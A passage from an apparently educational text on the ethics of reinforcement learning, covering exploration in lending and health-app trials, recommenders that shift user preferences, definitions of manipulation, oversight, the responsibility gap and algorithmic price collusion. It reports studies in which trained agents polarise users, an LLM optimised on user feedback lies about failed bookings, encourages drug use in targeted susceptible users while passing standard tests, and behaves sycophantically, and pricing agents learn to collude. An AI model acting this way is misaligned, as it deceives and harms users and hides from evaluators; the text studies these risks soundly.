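American lending law has traditionally focused on the inputs to a decision, such as whether the lender used an applicant's race. That check reveals little when the same inputs can lead to different results. Under European law, the test may be whether a comparable person received better treatment without justification. A refused applicant could point to an identical applicant whom the agent had accepted by chance. Lee and colleagues say such differences in treatment could break the law in some circumstances, but leave the question to further legal analysis.

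The lender could reply that everyone in the same position had the same chance of an exploratory loan, as in a fair lottery. A discrimination claim also normally requires a link to a characteristic such as sex or race, and pure chance creates no such link. The reply is much weaker if the chance differs between groups. Even a lawful lottery may anger customers, since people judge a random procedure partly by how familiar it is.

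### Groups the lender knows little about

Refusing to explore can also be unfair, because the bank learns the outcome only for the people it lends to, a problem called *selective feedback*. If it has rarely lent to a group, its estimates for that group are uncertain, and further refusals keep them uncertain.

Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 76% chance of repaying, below the bank's threshold of 80%. The bank has records of 850 borrowers like the first applicant but only 85 like the second. If it works out a 95% margin of error from these records, the margin is about 3 percentage points for the first applicant and 9 for the second. One of the rules that Lee and colleagues suggest is

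lend if estimated chance + margin of error > threshold

The bank refuses the first applicant (79%) and accepts the second (85%). It expects to lose 0.2 units on the loan, by the profit formula from the last section, but it also gets evidence about a group it hardly knows. If people like the second applicant repay 85% of the time, the bank will find this out and lend to more of them. If they repay 76% of the time, the margin will shrink as records accumulate, and the bank will stop lending to them.

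Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the rule depends on uncertainty rather than group membership. The difference is real, but it will not satisfy the first applicant, who was refused despite having the same estimated chance of repaying.

The second applicant may be worse off too. At 76%, a loan would raise their credit score by 21 points on average, by the figures in the last section. But the rule would also give a loan to someone with an estimate of 60% based on 20 similar borrowers, because the margin is then about 21 percentage points. If that estimate is right, the borrower has a 40% chance of default and their credit score falls by 15 points on average. Exploration can therefore wrong an individual while helping that person's group, particularly if the bank does not say that it expects to lose money on the loan. The gain to later borrowers does not compensate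 the one who defaulted.

To test how much exploration helps, Lee and colleagues simulated 20,000 loan applicants, with different kinds of bias in their circumstances or records. A simulated bank retrained its model each quarter on the loans it had made. In the versions with exploration, the bank set aside 2%, 5% or 10% of each quarter for borderline applicants. It chose among them at random, by favouring those more likely to repay, or by taking only those whose margin of error included the threshold.

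Across all the kinds of bias, the two targeted methods usually left smaller and less variable gaps in lending rates between groups than never exploring did. Favouring likely repayers was also the most profitable method in nearly every condition. So exploring where uncertainty is greater can help, but no method was best against every bias. When group membership also distorted the link between the bank's data and repayment, every method left large gaps.

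The result that the paper features most comes from a method that does not explore. It trains the model on an objective that counts refusals as well as loans. In the basic version, the bank gains g if a borrower repays and loses l if they default. It is also credited with g for refusing someone who would have defaulted and charged l for refusing someone who would have repaid. With g = 1 and l = 4, as in the bank example, and a repayment chance of ρ, the expected scores are

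lend: ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

refuse: (1 − ρ) − 4ρ = 1 − 5ρ

Lending scores higher whenever ρ is above 50%, even though the bank breaks even only at 80% and the average borrower starts to gain only above two-thirds.

In the simulations, the method greatly reduced the gaps between groups when the repayment records were biased. The main text reports little or no loss of profit, but in the fuller tests in the appendix the method was consistently the least profitable. It was also the least fair when the bias was in a proxy for applicants' income. The applicants were simulated because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the experiment can show how the methods respond to known biases but not which biases a real bank has.

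### Health apps that learn during a trial

Researchers who use RL in clinical trials have to settle in advance much of the design that developers of commercial agents can leave open. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) offers guidelines for these design decisions, based on the algorithm designed for Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an hour before the user's chosen brushing time, the agent decides whether to send a message. Its reward is how long the user then brushes, and it updates its policy once a week. The researchers call the design decisions a "one-way door" because changing the algorithm during a preregistered trial could invalidate the results.

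In their guidelines, Trella and colleagues advise developers to run many simulated trials first and to look beyond the average user. Suppose one algorithm gets everyone to brush for 100 seconds, while another gets 70% of users to brush for 130 seconds and the rest for only 60. The second has the higher average, 109 seconds. They recommend also reporting the 25th percentile, which is 100 seconds for the first algorithm and 60 for the second. They also suggest measuring how quickly the agent learns, which affects how long early participants receive poorly chosen messages. But all these measures are based on the reward, so they miss any burden it leaves out, such as annoyance.

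Scientific aims can require more exploration than the agent needs. If researchers want to estimate the effect of the messages afterwards, they may have to keep the probability of sending a message within limits set above 0 and below 1. With a minimum of 10%, a user who never uses the messages would still receive about 14 over 70 days. That may be a small burden for useful evidence, but participants bear it for the benefit of others, so the consent form should mention it.

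*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of HeartSteps, the walking app mentioned earlier, with 91 users. Five times a day, the agent used a form of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a suggestion. The team had chosen beforehand which three features might affect the value of a suggestion: the user's location, their engagement with the app, and how much their step count had varied at that time of day over the past week. The agent could not send anything while the user was driving, even if doing so would have helped it learn.

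After the trial, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the agent had really adapted to individuals. For some users, it appeared to have learned when suggestions worked, but an agent that acts partly at random can produce such patterns by chance. They therefore ran the agent on simulated users for whom a given feature made no difference and counted how often the same patterns appeared. For example, if 20 of the 91 real users showed a pattern and the simulations typically produced 18, there would be little evidence of personalisation.

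They call this "truth-in-advertising". It matters for consent in the next trial, because people may accept random messages in return for an app that adapts to them. The check came after the trial, so it could not protect that trial's participants. Monitoring during a trial is harder, since the algorithm has to run without constant human adjustment. Trella and colleagues therefore note that a simpler algorithm may be preferable, because it is easier to test and monitor.

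Guidance for trials of medical AI in general is also developing. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 American experts how seven established principles of research ethics apply to AI that works without a specialist's supervision. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a series of surveys and sees the earlier results before trying to agree. Their example was a tool that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease.

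Most of the experts thought equipoise raised much the same issues as in other medical trials. Several added that the uncertainty should concern what happens after the screening, such as whether patients get treatment, as well as the accuracy of the tool. The panel split evenly on whether evaluating AI differs significantly from evaluating other interventions.

It did agree on nine recommendations. One is that researchers should decide before the trial how large a performance gap between groups would lead them to modify the tool, monitor it or not deploy it. Consent forms should explain the AI's role in decisions about care and any other use of patients' data. Trials should compare the tool with existing care and check whether patients can obtain follow-up treatment.

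These recommendations suit RL, but the screening tool in the example does not explore. In a trial of an agent that keeps learning, the first and the hundredth participants may receive treatment under different policies. Researchers should therefore also tell participants in the consent form that their treatment will depend partly on chance and partly on other participants' results. They would need to repeat any comparison between groups made before enrolment as the policy changes.

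### Limits on exploration, and simulators

*Safe exploration* means learning while avoiding actions that could do serious harm. A simple example is the HeartSteps rule against sending messages to people who are driving. The rule works because the designers recognised the danger beforehand and the app could detect driving. An agent cannot apply such a rule to a harm that nobody has foreseen.

Developers can also confine exploration to cases where the likely loss is small. Lee and colleagues' simulated bank explored only with borderline applicants and refused anyone whose estimated chance of repayment was very low. This spares many people a probable default, but it leaves errors about everyone outside the borderline group uncorrected. In the last section's example, a bank estimated a 50% chance of repayment for a group in which 75% would repay. If the bank never explores with applicants whose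 estimated chance is below 60%, it will never correct that estimate.

Another approach is to limit the total loss. The health app could require that exploration never reduce walks by more than 5% of the number expected from always sending A. Message A produces 50 walks per 100 messages, so the app can lose at most 2.5 walks per 100 messages. In the worst case, B never works and each B message loses half a walk on average, so the agent can send five per 100 and stay within the limit. But this limit does not control who bears the loss. All five messages could go to the same person unless the designer also sets a limit for each user.

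A simulator lets the agent make its early mistakes without affecting anyone. Trella and colleagues recommend testing an algorithm in many versions of the simulated environment, including some in which users respond differently from one another or grow tired of messages. Their existing data came only from people who had received no messages, so they had to ask experts for plausible effects and build those into the simulated users. Such tests can show whether an algorithm would learn quickly if the experts were right, but not whether real people will find the messages helpful. Finding that out requires real users, so simulation reduces the number of bad options they receive, but their consent is still needed.

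## Agents that change what users want

An agent that explores learns which actions earn reward, and sometimes those actions change what users want. A health app may learn that after a year of prompts, people come to enjoy walking and need few further prompts. A video app may learn that people who have watched enough conspiracy videos will watch many more. In both cases the user's preferences are part of the environment, so the agent can earn more reward either by serving those preferences better or by shifting them towards ones that are easier to serve.

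### How changing a user can pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the mechanism by adding the user's preferences, θ, to the Markov decision process. Each action can then affect both the next state and the next preferences:

P(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A recommender whose reward is clicks or viewing time maximises the expected value of

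R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + R_θₙ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R_θ₁ is the reward as judged by the preferences the user has at step 1, and so on. The first action influences θ₂, and therefore how the user will judge what comes next.

In one example, Bob does not want conspiracy videos. Showing him one gives a reward of −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further video then gives a reward of 100. If leaving Bob alone gives 0, influencing him gives a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. An agent trained to maximize reward over three steps can therefore learn to influence Bob without any designer intending it. The agent doesn't need a concept of a conspiracy theorist, because the training algorithm only has to detect that viewing histories that start this way tend to bring more reward later.

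A one-step predictor has no such incentive within its objective. It maximises R_θ₁(s₁, a₁), which does not include θ₂, so it never accepts −100 now to get higher rewards from Bob later. But it will still change people when the action with the highest immediate reward also happens to change them. For example, clickbait gets more attention immediately but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A longer horizon helps here, as with the sensational clip earlier.

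The company can also supply an incentive to change users when its model lacks one. David Krueger and two colleagues point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a click predictor's incentive to change its users, as in the earlier football example, can stay hidden, so that the model behaves as if the incentive were absent until someone changes the training set-up. Suppose a company tests ten one-step predictors for three months each and keeps the one whose users watch the most. That choice rewards any changes to users that increased viewing over the three months, although no predictor's objective extended past a single click.

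### What counts as manipulation

Almost any system that deals with people influences them, so a definition of manipulation has to pick out some influence and not the rest. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, examine four elements that earlier definitions use. They do not settle on one definition, but together the elements give a strict one. A system manipulates a user if all of these hold:

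- *Incentive*: changing the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences increases the system's reward in training.
- *Intent*: the system changes the user as a systematic means to that reward, and not by accident.
- *Covertness*: the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the user ends up worse off than if the system had not acted this way.

Intent in this sense describes how the system works and does not require a mind. An agent can have an incentive to influence someone and never learn to act on it, or it can influence someone once by chance while exploring.

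Manipulation differs from persuasion in being covert. If a person knows about the attempt to change their mind and goes along with it, the system is persuading them. Coercion can also be open, since it works by leaving the person only one acceptable choice. Manipulation often involves deception but does not need to. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real plane crashes.

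Teaching meets the first two conditions. An RL tutor that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. But the students know it is trying to teach them, and they benefit. Giving people what they ask for may not change them at all, as when the video app plays cooking videos to someone who keeps choosing them. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *customisation*, where users set a robot's behaviour themselves, from changes that the robot initiates. Users can more easily notice and reverse what they set themselves.

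The health app is a harder case. Suppose a user asks it for help walking more. Ordinary prompts are not manipulation, because the user knows what they are for and wants the result. But the agent might learn that the most effective message is a false claim that the user's friends have already been out today. If it sends that message and the user walks more and becomes healthier, the strict definition does not count this as manipulation. That seems wrong, because the user asked for help but did not agree to be lied to.

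One solution is to count the loss of an informed choice as a harm in itself. But then almost all covert influence is harmful, including registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, which increases registrations largely because people rarely change a default. It is more natural to say that the first three elements determine whether something is manipulation, and that harm determines how serious it is. On this view, the false message is mild manipulation. An app that learned to make users anxious whenever they closed it would be a more serious case, and their request for help with walking would not authorize it.

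### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for something like intent. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if its policy sometimes makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

They built a simulation in which an agent makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The agent observes only how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many the user clicked. Tampering is possible because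 an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is loosely based on research into social media.

Tampering can get an agent more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article shown to the strong left user multiplies the chance of a click on a left-wing article by 1.1, from 40% up to a limit of 75%. Over 30 recommendations, an agent that always recommends left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. An agent that recommends seven right-wing articles first reaches the 75% limit and gets 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18. A one-step agent would never recommend the right-wing articles, because each has only a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing article.

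The trained agent found such a policy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the type of user, and the second quarter mainly recommending articles from the opposing side. In the second half, it recommended articles the user now wanted more than before. It did the same with partisan users who had not appeared in training, but not with the centrist, whose preferences it could not shift.

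The researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the experiment shows that an agent will find and use such a link where one exists, but not that real readers have one. A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy even though it gained little. The result is also mildly encouraging, because a company that ruled out deliberate tampering might lose few clicks.

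### Penalising shifts in preferences

To rule tampering out, a developer needs to know which changes the recommender caused. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare users with how they would have developed under a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. They call these changes *natural preference shifts*. The agent then maximises

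engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each addition. An agent that transforms its users can score well on the first term, but it loses on the other two if their earlier or undisturbed selves would have disliked the same items. In a simulation with equal weights, the average totals over a session were:

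| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised RL agent had the most engaged users, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by the standards those users started with. An engagement dashboard would not show this problem. The penalty fixed it but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company might disagree.

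A real developer cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. An agent trained and penalised with this model did almost as well. But the model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised agent trained in the same way, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. It still ranked the two agents correctly, so an audit based on it would have identified the better recommender but understated how bad the other one was.

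The penalised agent's combined score is high partly because the agent was trained to maximise that sum. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also chose a set-up in which RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The penalty also has a drawback for users. If someone would come to love astronomy only through good recommendations, the agent gets less credit for encouraging that interest, because the person doesn't develop it in the natural comparison.

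### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot users can tell the developer whether they liked a reply by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when this feedback becomes the reward. They started with a small, safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training raised the probability of replies the simulated users liked and lowered the probability of replies they disliked.

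Within a few rounds the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
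- In political conversations, it agreed with users' views however extreme they were.

The smoking case is closest to Bob's, because the model got higher ratings by changing what users did. Simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The therapy and political conversations lasted a single exchange, and there the model got higher ratings by pleasing users as they already were.

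The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Encouraging drug use in every conversation would have put off the other 98%, but the model learned to identify susceptible users from hints about their character in the conversations. It encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. This behaviour is hard to catch. A test on 50 randomly chosen users would include no susceptible user 36% of the time, and the model scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

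Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice than lying.

Williams and colleagues did not test their agents on real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they chose settings where they expected problems. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The study is therefore strong evidence that rewarding agents for approval is dangerous, but weaker evidence about whether agents slowly change what people want.

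### The GPT‑4o update and later evidence

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the model was too *sycophantic*, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

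The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as a further reward. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so rewarding user approval was probably one of several causes. The company's test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a flattering model cannot easily reveal the problem, because their answers measure much the same thing as the reward that helped cause it.

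OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But it also rewards the model for making users easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an assistant to keep her eating healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the long run than nagging her, and she ends up happy eating fast food.

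In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a model's sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. Training on these ratings would therefore favour sycophantic replies, even though they changed participants for the worse.

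Robots may have a stronger effect than text. Andriella and colleagues cite research in which people found physically present robots more persuasive than computers, though the findings on trust are mixed.

### Do real recommenders change attitudes?

Most of the experiments on RL use simulated people, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Field evidence on attitudes is mixed. During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change detectably. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered users' feeds on X for ten days to show more or fewer hostile partisan posts, which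 shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Smaller influences on behaviour are easier to find. *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) cites an experiment in which word suggestions on phones made people's writing shorter and more predictable. Facebook's study of emotional contagion also changed what people wrote, though only slightly.

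As sceptics argue, these results do not show an RL agent learning to change its users' preferences, but the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that there are none. The field experiments changed feeds for days or months, while an agent could influence a user for years. Outside researchers can rarely inspect a company's models, and the company has little reason to publish proof of manipulation.

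Varshney suggests measuring autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, an established psychological questionnaire that covers, among other things, how easily people feel controlled. A platform could compare the answers of users randomly assigned to different recommenders. This would detect pressure that users feel but could miss the covert influence that matters most for manipulation.

### Whose preferences count

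A measured change still has to be judged by someone's standards, and the user's earlier and later selves may disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Five of them show the range:

| Preferences used to judge the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each step | The agent gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
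| Those the user had at the start | The agent holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the user ends up with | The agent can do anything that the user finally approves of |
| Those the user would have developed without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping people improve on that path |
| All of them, each preferring the agent to no agent | Often the agent may do nothing at all |

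Serving even the user's initial preferences can lead to a bad result. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages this ambition until he becomes a poet, and he then hates the life.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If users must approve a change both before and after it happens, the walking app passes and Bob's recommender fails. The rule suits entertainment, where users lose little if the agent holds back. It suits therapy less well, because a patient may at first endorse the habits of thought that make them ill. The platform must also be willing to act on the answers even when doing so reduces viewing time.

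### The manipulation ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if those techniques meet all four of the following conditions. They must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

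The ban covers effects as well as objectives, and according to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" therefore may not exclude what an agent learned by itself. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, also from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, including by gaming human feedback, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

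Learned influence can therefore fall under the ban, but much of it would probably not meet the other conditions. A chatbot that deceived a user into taking dangerous drugs would be a strong candidate. A booking assistant that lied about a ticket might not cause significant harm. The ban is even harder to apply to the polarising recommender, because each article it recommends may be accurate and lawful, and it mainly affects what readers want rather than any one decision. The companion ban does not list gullibility as a vulnerability, so the users whom the chatbot singled out in Williams and colleagues' experiment would qualify only if they were also, for example, children or in severe poverty. The walking app is unlikely to be banned, because the preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, and users who know the purpose of an ordinary wellness app can still make informed decisions.

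Even in a strong case, it would be difficult to prove that an agent distorted someone's decision. A regulator would need a record of what the person saw and evidence of what they would have done without the agent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Lauren Willis's observation, in work on consumer law, that a company may personalise its messages so finely that it cannot later recover what a given customer saw.

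## Oversight and responsibility for learned behaviour

A regulator who suspects manipulation has to work out afterwards what an agent did. The people running the agent are better placed, because they can limit it beforehand, watch it and stop it. How well they can do this in practice also affects whether anyone deserves blame when the agent causes harm.

### Overseeing thousands of small decisions

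When a classifier marks medical scans as suspicious, a doctor can check each scan and decide what to do. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast this with an RL agent that constantly adjusts a building's energy use. If the agent set the heating in 200 rooms every five minutes, it would make 57,600 decisions a day, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 160 hours to review them. Each decision could also look harmless on its own. If the agent cooled a room by 0.1°C every five minutes, a reviewer would probably approve each change, even though the room would be 3°C colder after two and a half hours.

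Whittlestone and colleagues consider three alternatives. With *live monitoring*, someone watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. The building's manager could watch a display of room temperatures, but would notice only the faults it shows. If a motion sensor misses someone sitting still, the display shows an empty room at 15°C, which looks normal to the manager.

*Later review* means checking decisions after the agent has made them. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty and the manager checks 500 at random, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no faults. Monthly averages would be more useful, because they would show that one office is always cold.

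Limits set at design time don't require constant human attention. For example, the system could switch itself off and alert a person when a reading passes a threshold. Whittlestone and colleagues leave open whether that is enough oversight. If the minimum temperature is 18°C, an agent rewarded for saving energy might hold every room at 18.1°C, much as the driving agent with a cap on risk took as much risk as the cap allowed. The designer also has to decide what takes over after the system switches off, since a hospital can't go without heating in January.

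Oversight and responsibility are harder when an agent keeps learning during use. A review of its decisions in March may describe a policy it no longer follows in April. Developers can let the agent learn in steps and test each new version before release, as the makers of Cursor do with Composer. But a new version every five hours leaves people little time to study what has changed. Whittlestone and colleagues also expect economic pressure to trust systems with more decisions instead of waiting for slow human input. They raise the option of not deploying such agents until better oversight exists.

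### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when people lose control of a learning machine, there may be nobody left to blame. He starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for the things they use. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, even an unwritten one, tells users what the product will do and so passes control of it to them. No manual can do this for a machine whose behaviour changes after the sale. The argument is:

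1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack sufficient knowledge of, and control over, what it learns in use.
3. So nobody is fairly to blame for harm that results from what it learns.

Matthias thinks reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it removes the distinction between training and use. An agent that learns in use has to try things out, so its maker must permit errors instead of eliminating them.

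Matthias gives the example of an RL system that controls the lifts in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should learn to keep idle lifts there, and afterwards it should stop. One day it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias concludes that the maker cannot justly be held responsible, because it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

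### Testing the premises

The first premise needs an exception for people who are to blame for their own ignorance or loss of control. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car crashes, but still deserves blame for driving while exhausted. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, build this exception into the two conditions, so that ignorance excuses someone only if it isn't due to negligence, and loss of control only if it isn't due to recklessness. A maker who knows little about an agent because they never tested it therefore has no excuse.

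The second premise is true of the particular event. Nobody could have known that this executive would wait on that day. But the maker could have known that the reward allowed such waits. Suppose the agent minimises average waiting time for 1,000 passengers and can learn either of two policies:

everyone waits 40 seconds: average = 40 seconds

999 people wait 35 seconds and one waits 30 minutes: average = (999 × 35 + 1,800)/1,000 ≈ 36.8 seconds

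The agent selects the second policy. Before installing any lifts, the designer can calculate that if the agent minimised the average of the *squared* waiting times instead, the policies would score 1,600 and about 4,464, and it would select the first.

Matthias accepts that manufacturers can make statistical predictions, but argues that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. This sets the standard too high, because a car maker that knows one brake in 10,000 will fail is responsible for selling the cars even if it can't tell which brakes will fail. Matthias also concedes that the lift maker might be responsible for selling the system without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it may be the most important one for the executive.

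Two of his other cases are no more convincing. In one, a robot pet learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it injures a child. A designer who lets a robot change its own gait in a family home should expect collisions. In the other, a program for diagnosing lung cancer gives false alarms because its programmer chose to accept more of them to miss fewer cancers. The programmer may have chosen well and deserve no blame, but is still responsible for the choice.

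The second premise holds only for failures that nobody has seen before and that no reasonable test would reveal. Even for these failures, the conclusion holds only for a while. The first half-hour wait may be bad luck, but if the building's manager receives ten complaints and changes nothing, the next long wait is the manager's fault. A duty to monitor therefore narrows the gap over time, although it doesn't help the first person harmed.

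### Compensation without blame

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can require someone to pay without blaming them. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for certain harms whether or not it was at fault. The company profits from the agent, can insure against accidents and has a reason to prevent them. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways of sharing the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

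The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to take account of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Injured people don't have to prove that the maker was at fault, but they generally have to show that the product was defective. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the executive would get nothing.

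Strict liability also depends on tracing the harm to the agent, which can be impossible when, for example, kidney damage appears a year after an injection. People who have been harmed often want an explanation as well as money, and a company that pays without investigating cannot give them one.

### When a doctor follows the system's advice

The AI Clinician, the RL system that recommends doses for sepsis, is meant only to advise, which seems to leave responsibility with the doctor. Habli and colleagues agree that doctors know about and control their final choice. But doctors don't control or fully understand how the system reached its recommendation, and a heavy workload or a habit of relying on the system can influence even that choice.

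Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for doctors, who can either take the time to work out the best treatment themselves, in which case the system adds little, or accept its advice blindly, which leaves them with even less knowledge and control. If the system made one recommendation per patient every four hours, a unit with ten patients would receive 60 a day, and thinking about each for five minutes would take five hours.

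Doctors could ease the dilemma by concentrating their checks on advice that differs sharply from their own plans. If one recommendation in six differed that much, the checks would take 50 minutes. But doctors would need to make each plan before seeing the advice, and they would miss any mistake that the plan and the advice shared.

Doctors can catch some errors by examining the patient. Electronic records omit some of the fluid that patients lose, so the system may recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. A doctor who follows that advice without looking at the patient is at fault. Other errors are easier for developers to address. Since the system considers only the patient's current state, it may recommend a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. Its developers can see this from the specification, and can warn doctors or limit how much the dose may change at once.

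The AI Clinician's policy does not keep learning while in use, so Matthias's argument about continued learning does not apply to it. Doctors still lack knowledge because the system's reasoning is opaque, its data are incomplete and the evidence for its policy is weak, so freezing an agent's policy does not close the responsibility gap.

Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets both conditions for moral responsibility, and that assessments of accountability should include developers and safety engineers as well as doctors. Including them is fairer than blaming only whoever made the last decision. But it could also let each group blame the others, so a hospital would need to decide in advance who checks what.

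Habli and colleagues also recommend using data from actual practice to update the *safety case*, a document in which developers argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. The original safety case may assume that doctors will notice when a patient has too much fluid in their body, but doctors may look less carefully as they come to trust the system. A hospital could, for example, record how often doctors overrule the system's advice. If the rate fell from 30% to 2%, the advice might have improved or the doctors might have stopped checking it, and the hospital would have to find out which.

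### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Control is even weaker when agents from different companies learn from each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple RL agents would learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to.

Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round, each firm's agent chose one of 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. Its reward was its own firm's profit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The agents could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a simple method, to estimate the value of each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices. They chose at random at first and explored less over time.

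The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.93. The researchers measured collusion by

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The agents' gain, measured on a scale from 0% under competition to 100% under perfect collusion, was between 70% and 90% across the range of learning and exploration settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

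To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the other agent responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices usually recovered after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it.

A simple case shows why this response could discourage price cuts. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 14 once, then 6 in each of the next five rounds while both prices are low. The net gain from undercutting is

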